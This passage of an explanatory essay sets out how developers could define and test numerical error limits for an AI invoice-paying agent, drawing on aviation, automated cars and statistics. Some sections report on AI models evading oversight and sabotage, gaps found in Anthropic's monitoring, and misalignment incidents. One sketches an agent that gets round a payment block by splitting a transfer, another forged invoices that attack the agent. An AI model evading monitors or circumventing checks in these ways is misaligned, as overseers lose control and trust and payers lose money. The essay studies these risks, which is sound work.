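| Under €1,000 | 9 per 100,000 | 4,500 | €4.5 million |
| €1,000 to €50,000 | 0.9 per 100,000 | 450 | €22.5 million |
| €50,000 to €1 million | 1 per 10 million | 5 | €5 million |
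| Above €1 million | 1 per billion | 0.05 | No upper limit |

These add up to just under 5,000 wrong payments a year, so they meet the original criterion. The last column shows a weakness in the limit for losses between €1,000 and €50,000. Those errors can cost 50 times as much as the small ones, but the target requires them to be only ten times as rare. To reduce the permitted loss to €4.5 million, the developer would have to tighten this limit to about 0.18 per 100,000.

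Some regulators also divide the risk scale into zones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The invoice company could refuse to release an agent with more than 2 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices, release one with fewer than 0.2, and in between require extra safeguards, such as a phone call before any payment to a new account. Limits per plant-year or per invoice don't restrict the number of plants or invoices.

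### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known absolute target comes from aviation. Under American guidance from 1988, which Koessler and colleagues cite, a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

The number came from accident records. European certification guidance, known as AMC 25.1309, explains that serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

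10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure therefore began as a relative target, with earlier aircraft as the baseline. It also applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic system failure about once every 10 million hours. Quoting one in a billion as the requirement for the whole aircraft would therefore overstate it a hundredfold.

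No manufacturer could fly enough hours to demonstrate the figure. By the formula from the motorway example, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination will occur. If two flight computers fail independently, each once per 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in a hundred disables both computers, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes, such as a common power supply. European rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable.

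These calculations work for hardware. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate the probability of a software error, so aviation guidance instead requires a more rigorous development process the worse the consequences of an error would be. The billion-hour figure is therefore hard to apply to agents, since a language model has no components with known failure rates that a developer could multiply. To show that an agent meets the limit of one large loss per billion invoices, a developer would need a safeguard outside the model, such as a bank that blocks all transfers above €1 million until a person confirms them.

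The arithmetic of independent checks does apply to agents. Suppose the agent prepares 2 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices, and a separate check misses one error in ten. If the check is independent, 0.2 wrong payments per 10,000 get through, a fifth of the 1 per 10,000 that the criterion allows. Now suppose the check is a second copy of the same model. It shares a misunderstanding with the first copy that makes it approve half of the first copy's errors, and it misses one in ten of the rest. Then 1.1 wrong payments per 10,000 get through, so the agent fails the criterion.

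### What a good average can hide

A developer could meet an average target and still release an agent that many people would reject, for example because it moves risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, who never chose to ride in it. The car may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives on balance.

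Suppose 5% of the 50 million invoices come from foreign suppliers with unfamiliar account formats. The clerks make 2 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices for everyone, while the agent makes 0.5 for domestic suppliers and 10 for foreign ones:

| Supplier | Invoices per year | Wrong payments by clerks | Wrong payments by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 47.5 million | 9,500 | 2,375 |
| Foreign | 2.5 million | 500 | 2,500 |
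| Total | 50 million | 10,000 | 4,875 |

The agent passes with 0.975 per 10,000, although foreign suppliers now lose payments five times as often. The businesses that chose the agent save on wages, but the suppliers had no say in the choice. A developer can detect such an increase by setting a limit for each affected group as well as for the total. Some industries also give vulnerable people extra protection. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. However, each group supplies less data than the total, so with enough groups some will look worse off by chance.

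A good average safety record can also hide negligence. Koopman and Widen imagine pedestrian deaths falling by 90%, with every remaining death involving an automated car that rolled through a stop sign. They argue that courts judge the facts of each case, so having saved 1,000 lives does not excuse a driver for a homicide. American regulators also tend to act on specific dangerous features, regardless of a vehicle's overall crash rate. For example, Tesla had to recall cars that did not stop completely at stop signs.

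The equivalent for the invoice agent might be a rule that it must have someone phone the supplier before it pays a changed account. If 1% of invoices involve a change, the rule requires 500,000 calls a year, and an agent that skips one in a hundred skips 5,000. If one request in 500 is fraudulent, the skipped calls lead to only ten wrong payments, a small fraction of the 5,000 wrong payments that the criterion allows. But each of the ten suppliers could show that the agent had ignored a basic precaution. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on skipped calls as a share of changed accounts.

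The total should include cases in which the agent was not to blame. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human drivers. The drivers behind may be legally at fault every time, but the robotaxis could still be braking in ways that nobody expects. Koopman and Widen want automated cars to do better than human drivers both on at-fault crashes and on all crashes. Likewise, if an invoice agent pays a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's email account, that payment should count in the agent's total even if the agent followed every rule.

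Finally, the average does not show how errors cluster. When 1,000 businesses run the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. Suppose scattered mistakes cause 2,500 wrong payments a year, and once a decade a faulty update causes another 25,000 over a single weekend. The long-run average is still 5,000 a year, but the agent makes half as many errors as the criterion allows in nine years out of ten, and more than five times the allowed number in the remaining year. Bank staff who can trace 14 misdirected payments a day could not trace 25,000 before the recipients had emptied their accounts.

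Other industries handle this problem with the F/N diagram, which Koessler and colleagues describe. It plots the frequency of accidents, F, against the number of deaths, N, and regulators can draw a limit on it that becomes stricter as N grows. The invoice company could allow an event with at least 1,000 wrong payments at most once in ten years, and one with at least 10,000 at most once in 500 years. The faulty update would then break the limit, even though the average does not. The company could reduce the size of the worst event by giving each update to 1% of customers first. This would cut the 25,000 wrong payments to about 250 if the company noticed the fault before the next stage.

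### Several criteria, and the case for keeping the average

Koopman and Widen's alternative to a single average is a list of six criteria, all of which an automated car should meet. They suggest that the list might serve as a template for other safety-critical automation. Adapted to the invoice agent, it could look like this:

| Criterion for cars | Possible version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
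| Positive risk balance under like-for-like conditions | Fewer wrong payments than clerks who use the same software checks |
| Minimal transfer of risk, and none onto vulnerable groups | No group of suppliers fares worse than it did with clerks |
| Almost no negligent driving, and good defensive driving | Almost no skipped checks, and alertness to ordinary mistakes by suppliers |
| Conformity with the industry's safety standards | Conformity with recognised standards for payments and software security |
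| No unreasonable risk from any single behaviour | The developer repairs each known fault if the cost is reasonable, whatever the average |
| Attention to ethics and equity, including accountability | The supplier of the agent answers for its faults |

The last criterion includes avoiding what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a design that shifts blame from a technical system onto the nearest person. Koopman and Widen's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The distracted safety driver received a criminal sentence, but Uber faced no criminal charge, although investigators found its safety culture deeply deficient. A clerk who must approve 2,000 of the agent's payments in half an hour would be similarly exposed to blame for the agent's mistakes.

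The list rules out several kinds of bad release that an average would allow, but it is harder to apply because "vanishingly small" negligence has no numerical threshold and the criteria can conflict. For instance, phoning every supplier that changes its bank account prevents fraud but delays payments to small firms that need the money.

Supporters of the average can reply that refusing a release also does harm. According to Koopman and Widen, Kalra and Groves hold that any measurable reduction in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner. In the example with foreign suppliers, waiting a year for a repair would spare them 2,000 wrong payments but cause 7,125 more for domestic suppliers. A developer who looked at each fault separately, rather than at the totals, would miss this. Koopman and Widen accept the comparison, since positive risk balance is the first of their criteria, but point out that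 in the early years vehicles drive too few miles to measure a fatality rate.

The invoice company can avoid choosing between the two groups by letting the agent pay domestic suppliers and leaving foreign invoices to the clerks until the repair is ready. That gives 2,375 + 500 = 2,875 wrong payments, fewer than either alternative, and nobody is worse off. Restricting the scope of a release will often settle this kind of dispute for agents, because sorting invoices is much easier than keeping a car away from pedestrians. Such a restriction doesn't help when the agent can't recognise the dangerous cases or when a flaw affects every supplier at once.

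### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

For the most capable AI models, the debate has mostly concerned catastrophes, such as a model helping terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them base these on a model's capabilities instead of an estimate of risk.

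A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a weapon, that triggers additional safeguards. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, a company might accept no more than a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Because this limit applies to total risk, it accounts for the harm that even a low rate per task can cause across an enormous number of tasks. But a company cannot calculate this probability by counting such events and dividing by the number of tasks, so it has to estimate it by modeling how an attack might unfold.

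Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is too much, map the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, and then work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. They argued that this would let companies measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and that fixing the limit in advance would make it harder to declare an awkward result acceptable afterwards. They also noted that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Because risk estimates were so unreliable, they recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and they considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

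Two years later, the estimates are still the weak point. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. A numerical threshold would make the claims more precise, but would help little if nobody could estimate the quantity it limits.

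For agents that do ordinary work, the industry consortium MLCommons has proposed a ladder of maturity levels. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, rate an agent separately for each kind of task:

| Level | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|
| R0 | Research benchmarks suggest that it may be able to do the task |
| R1 | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
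| R2 | It stays within its intended task |
| R3 | It protects confidential data, stays under the user's control and copes with unusual situations |
| R4 | It resists attackers and people who want to misuse it |
| R5 | It is predictable and consistent, and can explain its actions |

As in Koopman and Widen's list, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. An invoice agent that handles ordinary bills perfectly but also pays forged ones would not reach R4. The order of the levels also saves effort, since nobody has to build an expensive security test for a task that no agent can do. As of December 2025, no task had moved from R0 to R1. McGregor and colleagues looked at how often agents passed four runs in a row on airline booking, retail orders and phone support, and judged the results too poor for R1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each run, passes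 four in a row only 66% of the time. But the move to R1 depends on a qualitative judgement, so a buyer can't translate a level into wrong payments per 10,000 invoices.

### How companies decide on releases now

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed arguments about its models' residual risk, but it states the conclusions in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, but readers can't tell from these labels how much the estimated risk increased.

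Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the source of the August rating, is structured like a calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic divides the total risk into several kinds of misalignment and considers roughly how likely each is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would stop it. Multiplying those factors and adding up the results would give an expected harm, much like the sum over situations for the invoice agent. But most of the factors are words such as "low" or "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied precisely. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low probabilities lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

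The central claim, according to the post, is that the models are unlikely to be able to evade Anthropic's oversight in secret. Much of the remaining argument infers that sabotage is rare because none has been observed, which is sound only if sabotage would have been visible. The invoice developer faces the same problem when estimating the share of errors that reviewers detect. Anthropic's monitoring has had gaps. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking parts of it.

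METR also reviewed the August ratings, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A low rating that rests on limited ability may not hold for a more capable model, so it is a weak basis for a lasting release criterion.

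Capability thresholds have not removed the need for judgement either. METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

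In September 2026, Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, after a wave of misalignment incidents. Companies can evidently respond to incidents without first using them to estimate a probability of harm. But a slowdown in training gives outsiders little evidence of how much residual risk either company would accept in a released model.

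There is no well-known case of an AI developer publishing a numerical rate of harm as a condition for releasing an agent, though a supplier may have agreed to one in a private contract. OpenAI publishes rates of unwanted behaviour per 100,000 turns, but a measured rate becomes a release condition only when the company states in advance which value would stop the release.

Targets for catastrophic risk lack numbers partly because so little about catastrophes can be measured. The company supplying an invoice agent has less excuse for omitting a number, because wrong payments are common enough to count. Before testing begins, it could publish its limit of 1 wrong payment per 10,000 invoices, along with its limits for larger losses and for each group of suppliers. If the agent then made 1.3 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices, customers would know it had failed, and they would notice if the company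 later raised the limit to 1.5.

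## How much testing shows that a target is met

Suppose the company's limit is 1 wrong payment per 10,000 invoices, and the developer of the invoice agent tests a new release on 10,000 invoices and finds no wrong payments. An agent with an error rate of twice the limit would also get this result about 14% of the time, so the developer needs a longer test to rule out luck.

### The rule of three

If every invoice has the same chance p of a wrong payment, independently of the others, then n invoices all go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

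(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from ln(20) = 2.996, as in the motorway example. Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim only that the death rate is below about 3%.

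To show that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs a test of 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment. The current agent, at 2 per 10,000, would make about six errors in such a test and has a 0.25% chance of making none. If the company also sets a limit of 1 in 100 million for a severe harm, such as destroying payment records that have no backup, the test needs 300 million invoices, as many as the agent would process for all 1,000 customers in six years.

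The 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the agent was, before testing, to meet it.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. The developer can allow one or two errors in exchange for a longer test:

| Errors allowed | Invoices for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Invoices for a limit of 1 in 100 million | Chance of passing for an agent with half the permitted error rate |
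|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300 million | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 474 million | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630 million | 39% |

To give the agent in the last column an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need to test about 194,000 invoices and allow up to 12 errors. An agent with a tenth of the permitted error rate would need far fewer invoices, and would pass the 30,000-invoice test 74% of the time.

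The developer has to fix the number of allowed errors before the test starts. Suppose it plans to allow none, but extends the test to 47,400 invoices after finding one error and to 63,000 after finding a second. An agent exactly at the limit would then pass more than 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Missed errors also weaken the test. If reviewers find only 80% of wrong payments, the test needs 37,500 invoices with no errors found, rather than 30,000.

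### Proving that an agent beats people

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on automated cars by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 275 million miles by June 2026, but with many versions of the software. The difficulty is mostly with deaths, since the same test takes 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

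Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If λ is the fleet's true rate and λ_H the human rate, the distance needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_H − λ))²,

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement. For a fleet 20% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Leaving out the 0.842 brings this down to 5 billion miles, but then a fleet that really is 20% safer has only an even chance of proving it. For a fleet 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so a quarter of the improvement takes about 19 times the driving.

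Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that these figures are still optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, people under-report injuries and crashes, and driving keeps getting safer. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

The invoice company has the same difficulty. Its clerks make 2 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices. Suppose the true rate for a new release of the agent is 1 per 10,000. If the clerks' rate were known exactly, the developer would need about 97,000 invoices for an 80% chance of showing that the agent is better. If the clerks' rate must also be estimated from a sample, chance affects both counts, and the developer needs about 190,000 invoices paid by the agent and another 190,000 paid by clerks. If the agent makes only 20% fewer wrong payments than the clerks, the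 developer needs about 1.4 million of each.

More testing of the agent can't fully make up for a poorly measured human baseline. With fewer than roughly 90,000 audited clerk invoices, the developer would have less than an 80% chance of showing the twofold difference, even if it knew the agent's rate perfectly. A department that pays 50,000 invoices a year needs almost two years to produce that many. This is a good reason to use the human baseline to set a fixed limit before testing, as the company did with its 1 in 10,000, and to settle the argument about the clerks' true rate separately.

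Kalra and Paddock also mention that testing needs fewer miles if regulators require evidence only that a car is at most slightly worse than a human driver, and the car is in fact better.

### When invoices are not separate trials

The 3/n rule holds only for independent trials with a constant probability of failure, a condition stated in O’Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook. The invoice agent pays 20 invoices per session with a shared context, so a mistake in its notes can affect several payments. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect,

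D = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of invoices per session and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two invoices in the same session. When errors are rare, r is roughly the chance that a second invoice in a session is wrong, given that the first is. With m = 20 and r = 0.1, each wrong payment comes with 1.9 others on average, so D = 2.9. The 30,000 invoices become 87,000.

The correction is approximate because it is meant for averages, not for a count of zero. For a clean test, the exact multiplier is the average number of wrong payments in an affected session, which is never larger than D, so the 87,000 figure is slightly conservative.

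The developer can't estimate r from a test with no errors, so they have to estimate it from an earlier release. If that release's 40 wrong payments fell in 40 different sessions, r is close to zero and 30,000 invoices are enough. If they fell in eight sessions with five each, every wrong payment had four others among the 19 remaining invoices in its session. Then r is about 0.21, D is 5, and the test needs 150,000 invoices.

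Errors can also cluster by supplier, because invoices from one supplier share a layout that the agent may misread every time. If the 87,000 invoices came from 200 suppliers with 435 each, even a correlation of 0.01 within a supplier would give a design effect of 5.3. The test would then be about as informative as 16,000 independent invoices, before correcting for sessions.

When one scenario is repeated many times, m/D approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.1 a million runs of one invoice provide about as much evidence as ten independent invoices. The correlation may well be higher, since Nguyen and Fithian found that most sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task had the same result every time. A million clean runs show that the agent very rarely fails on that invoice, but if the invoice doesn't include a forged change of bank details, they don't test how the agent handles one. At r = 0.1, a developer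 who needs the equivalent of 30,000 independent invoices has to find at least 3,000 different ones, however often it repeats them.

### What testing cannot reach

In the early 1990s, engineers were putting software into aircraft and trains that were required to have fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours. Two papers from 1993 showed why nobody could confirm such low rates by testing.

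Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the best possible result, a long test with no failures. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has completed 1,000 clean hours therefore has an even chance of completing another 1,000. An observer must see a billion clean hours before the chance of another billion is even. If the invoice agent served all 1,000 customers for a year without destroying any records, the chance of another clean year would be 50%, and the chance of another ten would be 9%.

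Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could close the gap. A good record with similar systems helps only a little. With no other knowledge, the expected chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a team whose last ten systems all met their requirement has a 92% chance with the next. Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the testing time was 22 times the average time between failures achieved by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the old one, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

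In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long a tester would wait to see a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the wait is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

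These arguments imply that testing the agent alone could show that it meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the system so that it relies less on the software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk.

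The invoice company could do the same with its payment records. If the agent tries to delete them on fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices, and a permission system wrongly allows fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those attempts, the records are lost less than once per 100 million invoices. Showing each rate takes 30,000 trials without a failure, while testing the combined rate directly would take 300 million. However, if each bound has 95% confidence, confidence in their product may be as low as 90%. The attempts in the second test also have to resemble those the agent would make, since a permission system that blocks the obvious command may still allow a script that deletes the same records.

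### Adding modest prior evidence

The developer usually has some evidence about a release's error rate before the test begins. For example, the release may have done well in simulation, and earlier releases built the same way may have met their targets. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the test results. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how probable different error rates are before the test, and updates it with the test data. The result directly gives the probability, such as 95%, that the agent's error rate is below the limit.

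But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a new agent, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the details. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. In their conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a confidence θ that the rate meets some engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p. The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable result. When the test is clean, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit, where bad systems are hardest to tell from good ones. The confidence after n clean trials is then at least

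c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n],

so the number of trials needed is

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent is 90% confident that the release makes at most 1 wrong payment per 100,000 invoices, ten times better than the limit. For 95% confidence that it meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs

n = ln[(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9)] / 0.00009 ≈ 8,300

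clean invoices, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. With a prior confidence of 50%, it needs 33,000, and with 10%, it needs 57,000. In the driving example by Zhao and colleagues, the goal is a hundredth of the human fatality rate. Matching human drivers then takes 69 million clean miles at 90% prior confidence and 476 million at 10%, on either side of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

If the test finds an error, the strong prior increases the number of invoices required. The method needs a lower limit on the error rate, so suppose the developer also states that no payment agent could do better than 1 error in 10 million invoices. After one wrong payment, the same 90% prior requires about 77,000 invoices, more than the 47,400 of the ordinary test that allows one error. This is because, in the worst case, the developer assigned the 90% probability to a nearly perfect agent, which would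 hardly ever have made that error. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars, where one death raises the required distance far more under their method than under standard priors.

The most serious objection is that the conclusion can depend mostly on the prior. A developer who claims 95% prior confidence needs no testing to reach 95%. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that software engineers often make strong claims for particular methods with little statistical evidence. Agents have an even shorter track record, and the person who chooses θ often wants to release the product. An outside assessor could set θ instead, and the developer could publish the result for several values of θ. One built-in safeguard is that no amount of failure-free testing can support a bound stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in one.

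Other statisticians object to this conservatism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, since a deliberately pessimistic bound can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that the 3/n rule's pessimism builds up when analysts combine several bounds. Suppose the developer tests ten equally common types of invoice, 3,000 of each, and finds no errors. The bound for each type is 1 in 1,000, and so is the average of the ten bounds, but pooling all 30,000 invoices gives a bound of 1 in 10,000. A bound is suitable for deciding whether an agent has passed, but the company needs a best estimate with its uncertainty to choose between two agents or estimate next year's losses.

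### Cheap runs and changing software

Agents are much easier to test than cars. A session of the invoice agent lasts 15 minutes, so 30,000 invoices take 375 hours one session at a time and less than four hours with 100 sessions in parallel. Even 300 million invoices would take only 16 days with 10,000 parallel sessions. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets even their extreme target, if the system receives one input a month and a tester can run it in a tenth of a second. They left such systems out of their argument because their paper was about real-time systems, and engineers don't usually class these as real-time.

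Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it. If a person needs two minutes to check a payment, checking 300 million payments takes 10 million hours. Software can do the checking if the developer generates the invoices and so knows the right answers, but then the invoices resemble one another. With 10,000 templates, 30,000 invoices from each, and a correlation of 0.01 within a template, the 300 million invoices give about as much information as a million independent ones. That supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 330,000. Running the tests in parallel solves the shortage of time, but it doesn't make the invoices more varied.

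Frequent changes are the bigger disadvantage. The developer may rewrite the agent's instructions every week, add a tool every month and replace the underlying model twice a year. A release that serves all 1,000 customers for a month handles about 4 million invoices. Even a perfect record over that month supports a bound of only about 1 in 1.4 million, which is about 70 times weaker than the severe-harm limit. The company that supplies the model may also change it without the developer's knowledge, and then part of the test record describes a product that no longer exists. Fixing the model version in the contract prevents this, at least until the supplier retires that version.

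The assumption of a constant failure probability doesn't hold when attackers choose the inputs. A fraudster can buy access to the same model, try thousands of forged invoices in private and send the one that works to every customer. Other drivers don't usually study a robotaxi this way to make it crash. An agent could handle 30,000 honest invoices correctly and then fail on all 1,000 copies of the forgery. Testing more honest invoices would not have bounded this risk, because the sample didn't include the forgery. The developer can report how long skilled testers searched without finding a successful attack, but it cannot use the 3/n rule to convert those hours into a failure rate.

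### When old evidence still counts

Statistical testing usually assumes that any change to a system or its use invalidates earlier results. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, point out that a manufacturer would then have to restart testing after every update, however small. Ignoring the change would be worse, since most updates could in principle introduce a fault.

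Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version of a car must drive, depending on how confident engineers are that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers under the strong prior. If engineers are certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. At 80%, B needs more miles than A did because A's evidence applies to B only through an uncertain comparison, and B has no strong prior of its own.

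With this calculation, more good evidence about A can also eventually lower confidence in B. If A turns out to be almost perfect, the engineers have more reason to doubt that B is as good. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this with a stronger assumption, that B is no worse than A with probability φ, whatever A's true failure rate. They call this unconditional improvement. An added safety monitor can justify the assumption if it can only stop dangerous actions, because B then fails only in situations where A would also have failed.

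Under this assumption, good evidence about A always helps, but however long A has run without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in B can't exceed φ until B has results of its own. After that, the earlier formula applies with φ in place of θ. A developer who is 90% sure that a change to the invoice agent is harmless, and who has unlimited clean evidence from the old release, still needs 8,300 clean invoices from the new one to reach 95% confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's success formula, a φ of 95% would be justified after 18 changes of the same kind in a row, each tested well enough for the developer to know that it was harmless.

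Aviation gives a reason not to set φ too high. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, report that each new generation of airliners at first had a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, and after five to ten years had the lowest rate. This happened even though aircraft makers change their designs cautiously and investigate every serious accident.

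For the invoice agent, the case for carrying evidence over depends on the kind of change:

| Change | How much old evidence counts |
|---|---|
| A new check that can only block payments | Most of it, if the agent cannot get around the check |
| Limiting the agent to domestic suppliers | The results for domestic suppliers, if nothing else changes |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Little, until a fresh test shows that behaviour is similar |
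| A new tool | Little, even for old tasks, because the agent may now do them differently |
| A new underlying model | Almost none, except as a reason for a modest prior |

The argument in the first row is weaker for agents than for cars. When a payment check blocks a transfer of €60,000, the agent may split it into two transfers of €30,000 that both go through. The new version then does something the old one never did, so the argument that it can fail only where the old one failed no longer holds. The developer has to test what the agent does after a transfer is blocked before relying on the old record.

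Even when the old error rate no longer counts, the developer can rerun the 200,000 invoices in the log and review only the differences. If a new model makes the correct payment on 199,400 of them, people need to review only the other 600, so a large test of a completely different agent takes a few days. The developer needs separate invoices for repairing the agent and for approving it, because an agent with a special rule for each of the 40 known errors would get all 200,000 right. The 3/n rule would give a bound of 1 in 67,000 for that agent, even though it might be no better than before on next month's invoices.

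## Forecasting the rate before release and checking it in use

The developer of the invoice agent can rerun logged invoices to see where a new release differs from the old one. The same log can also provide a forecast. If the developer writes down the error rate it expects before release, it can compare that number with the real rate a month later and learn how far to trust the next forecast. OpenAI has tested this approach on its chat models under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

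1. Draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each response. The share it flags in each category is the forecast.
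5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If Y is the current model and X the new one, the forecast for category c is

r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y),

where r_c(X → Y) is the flagged share when X continues conversations that users had with Y. The approximation holds if people will use the new model much as they used the old one, so that the operational profile stays the same, and if the simulated product works like the real one.

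### How good the forecasts were

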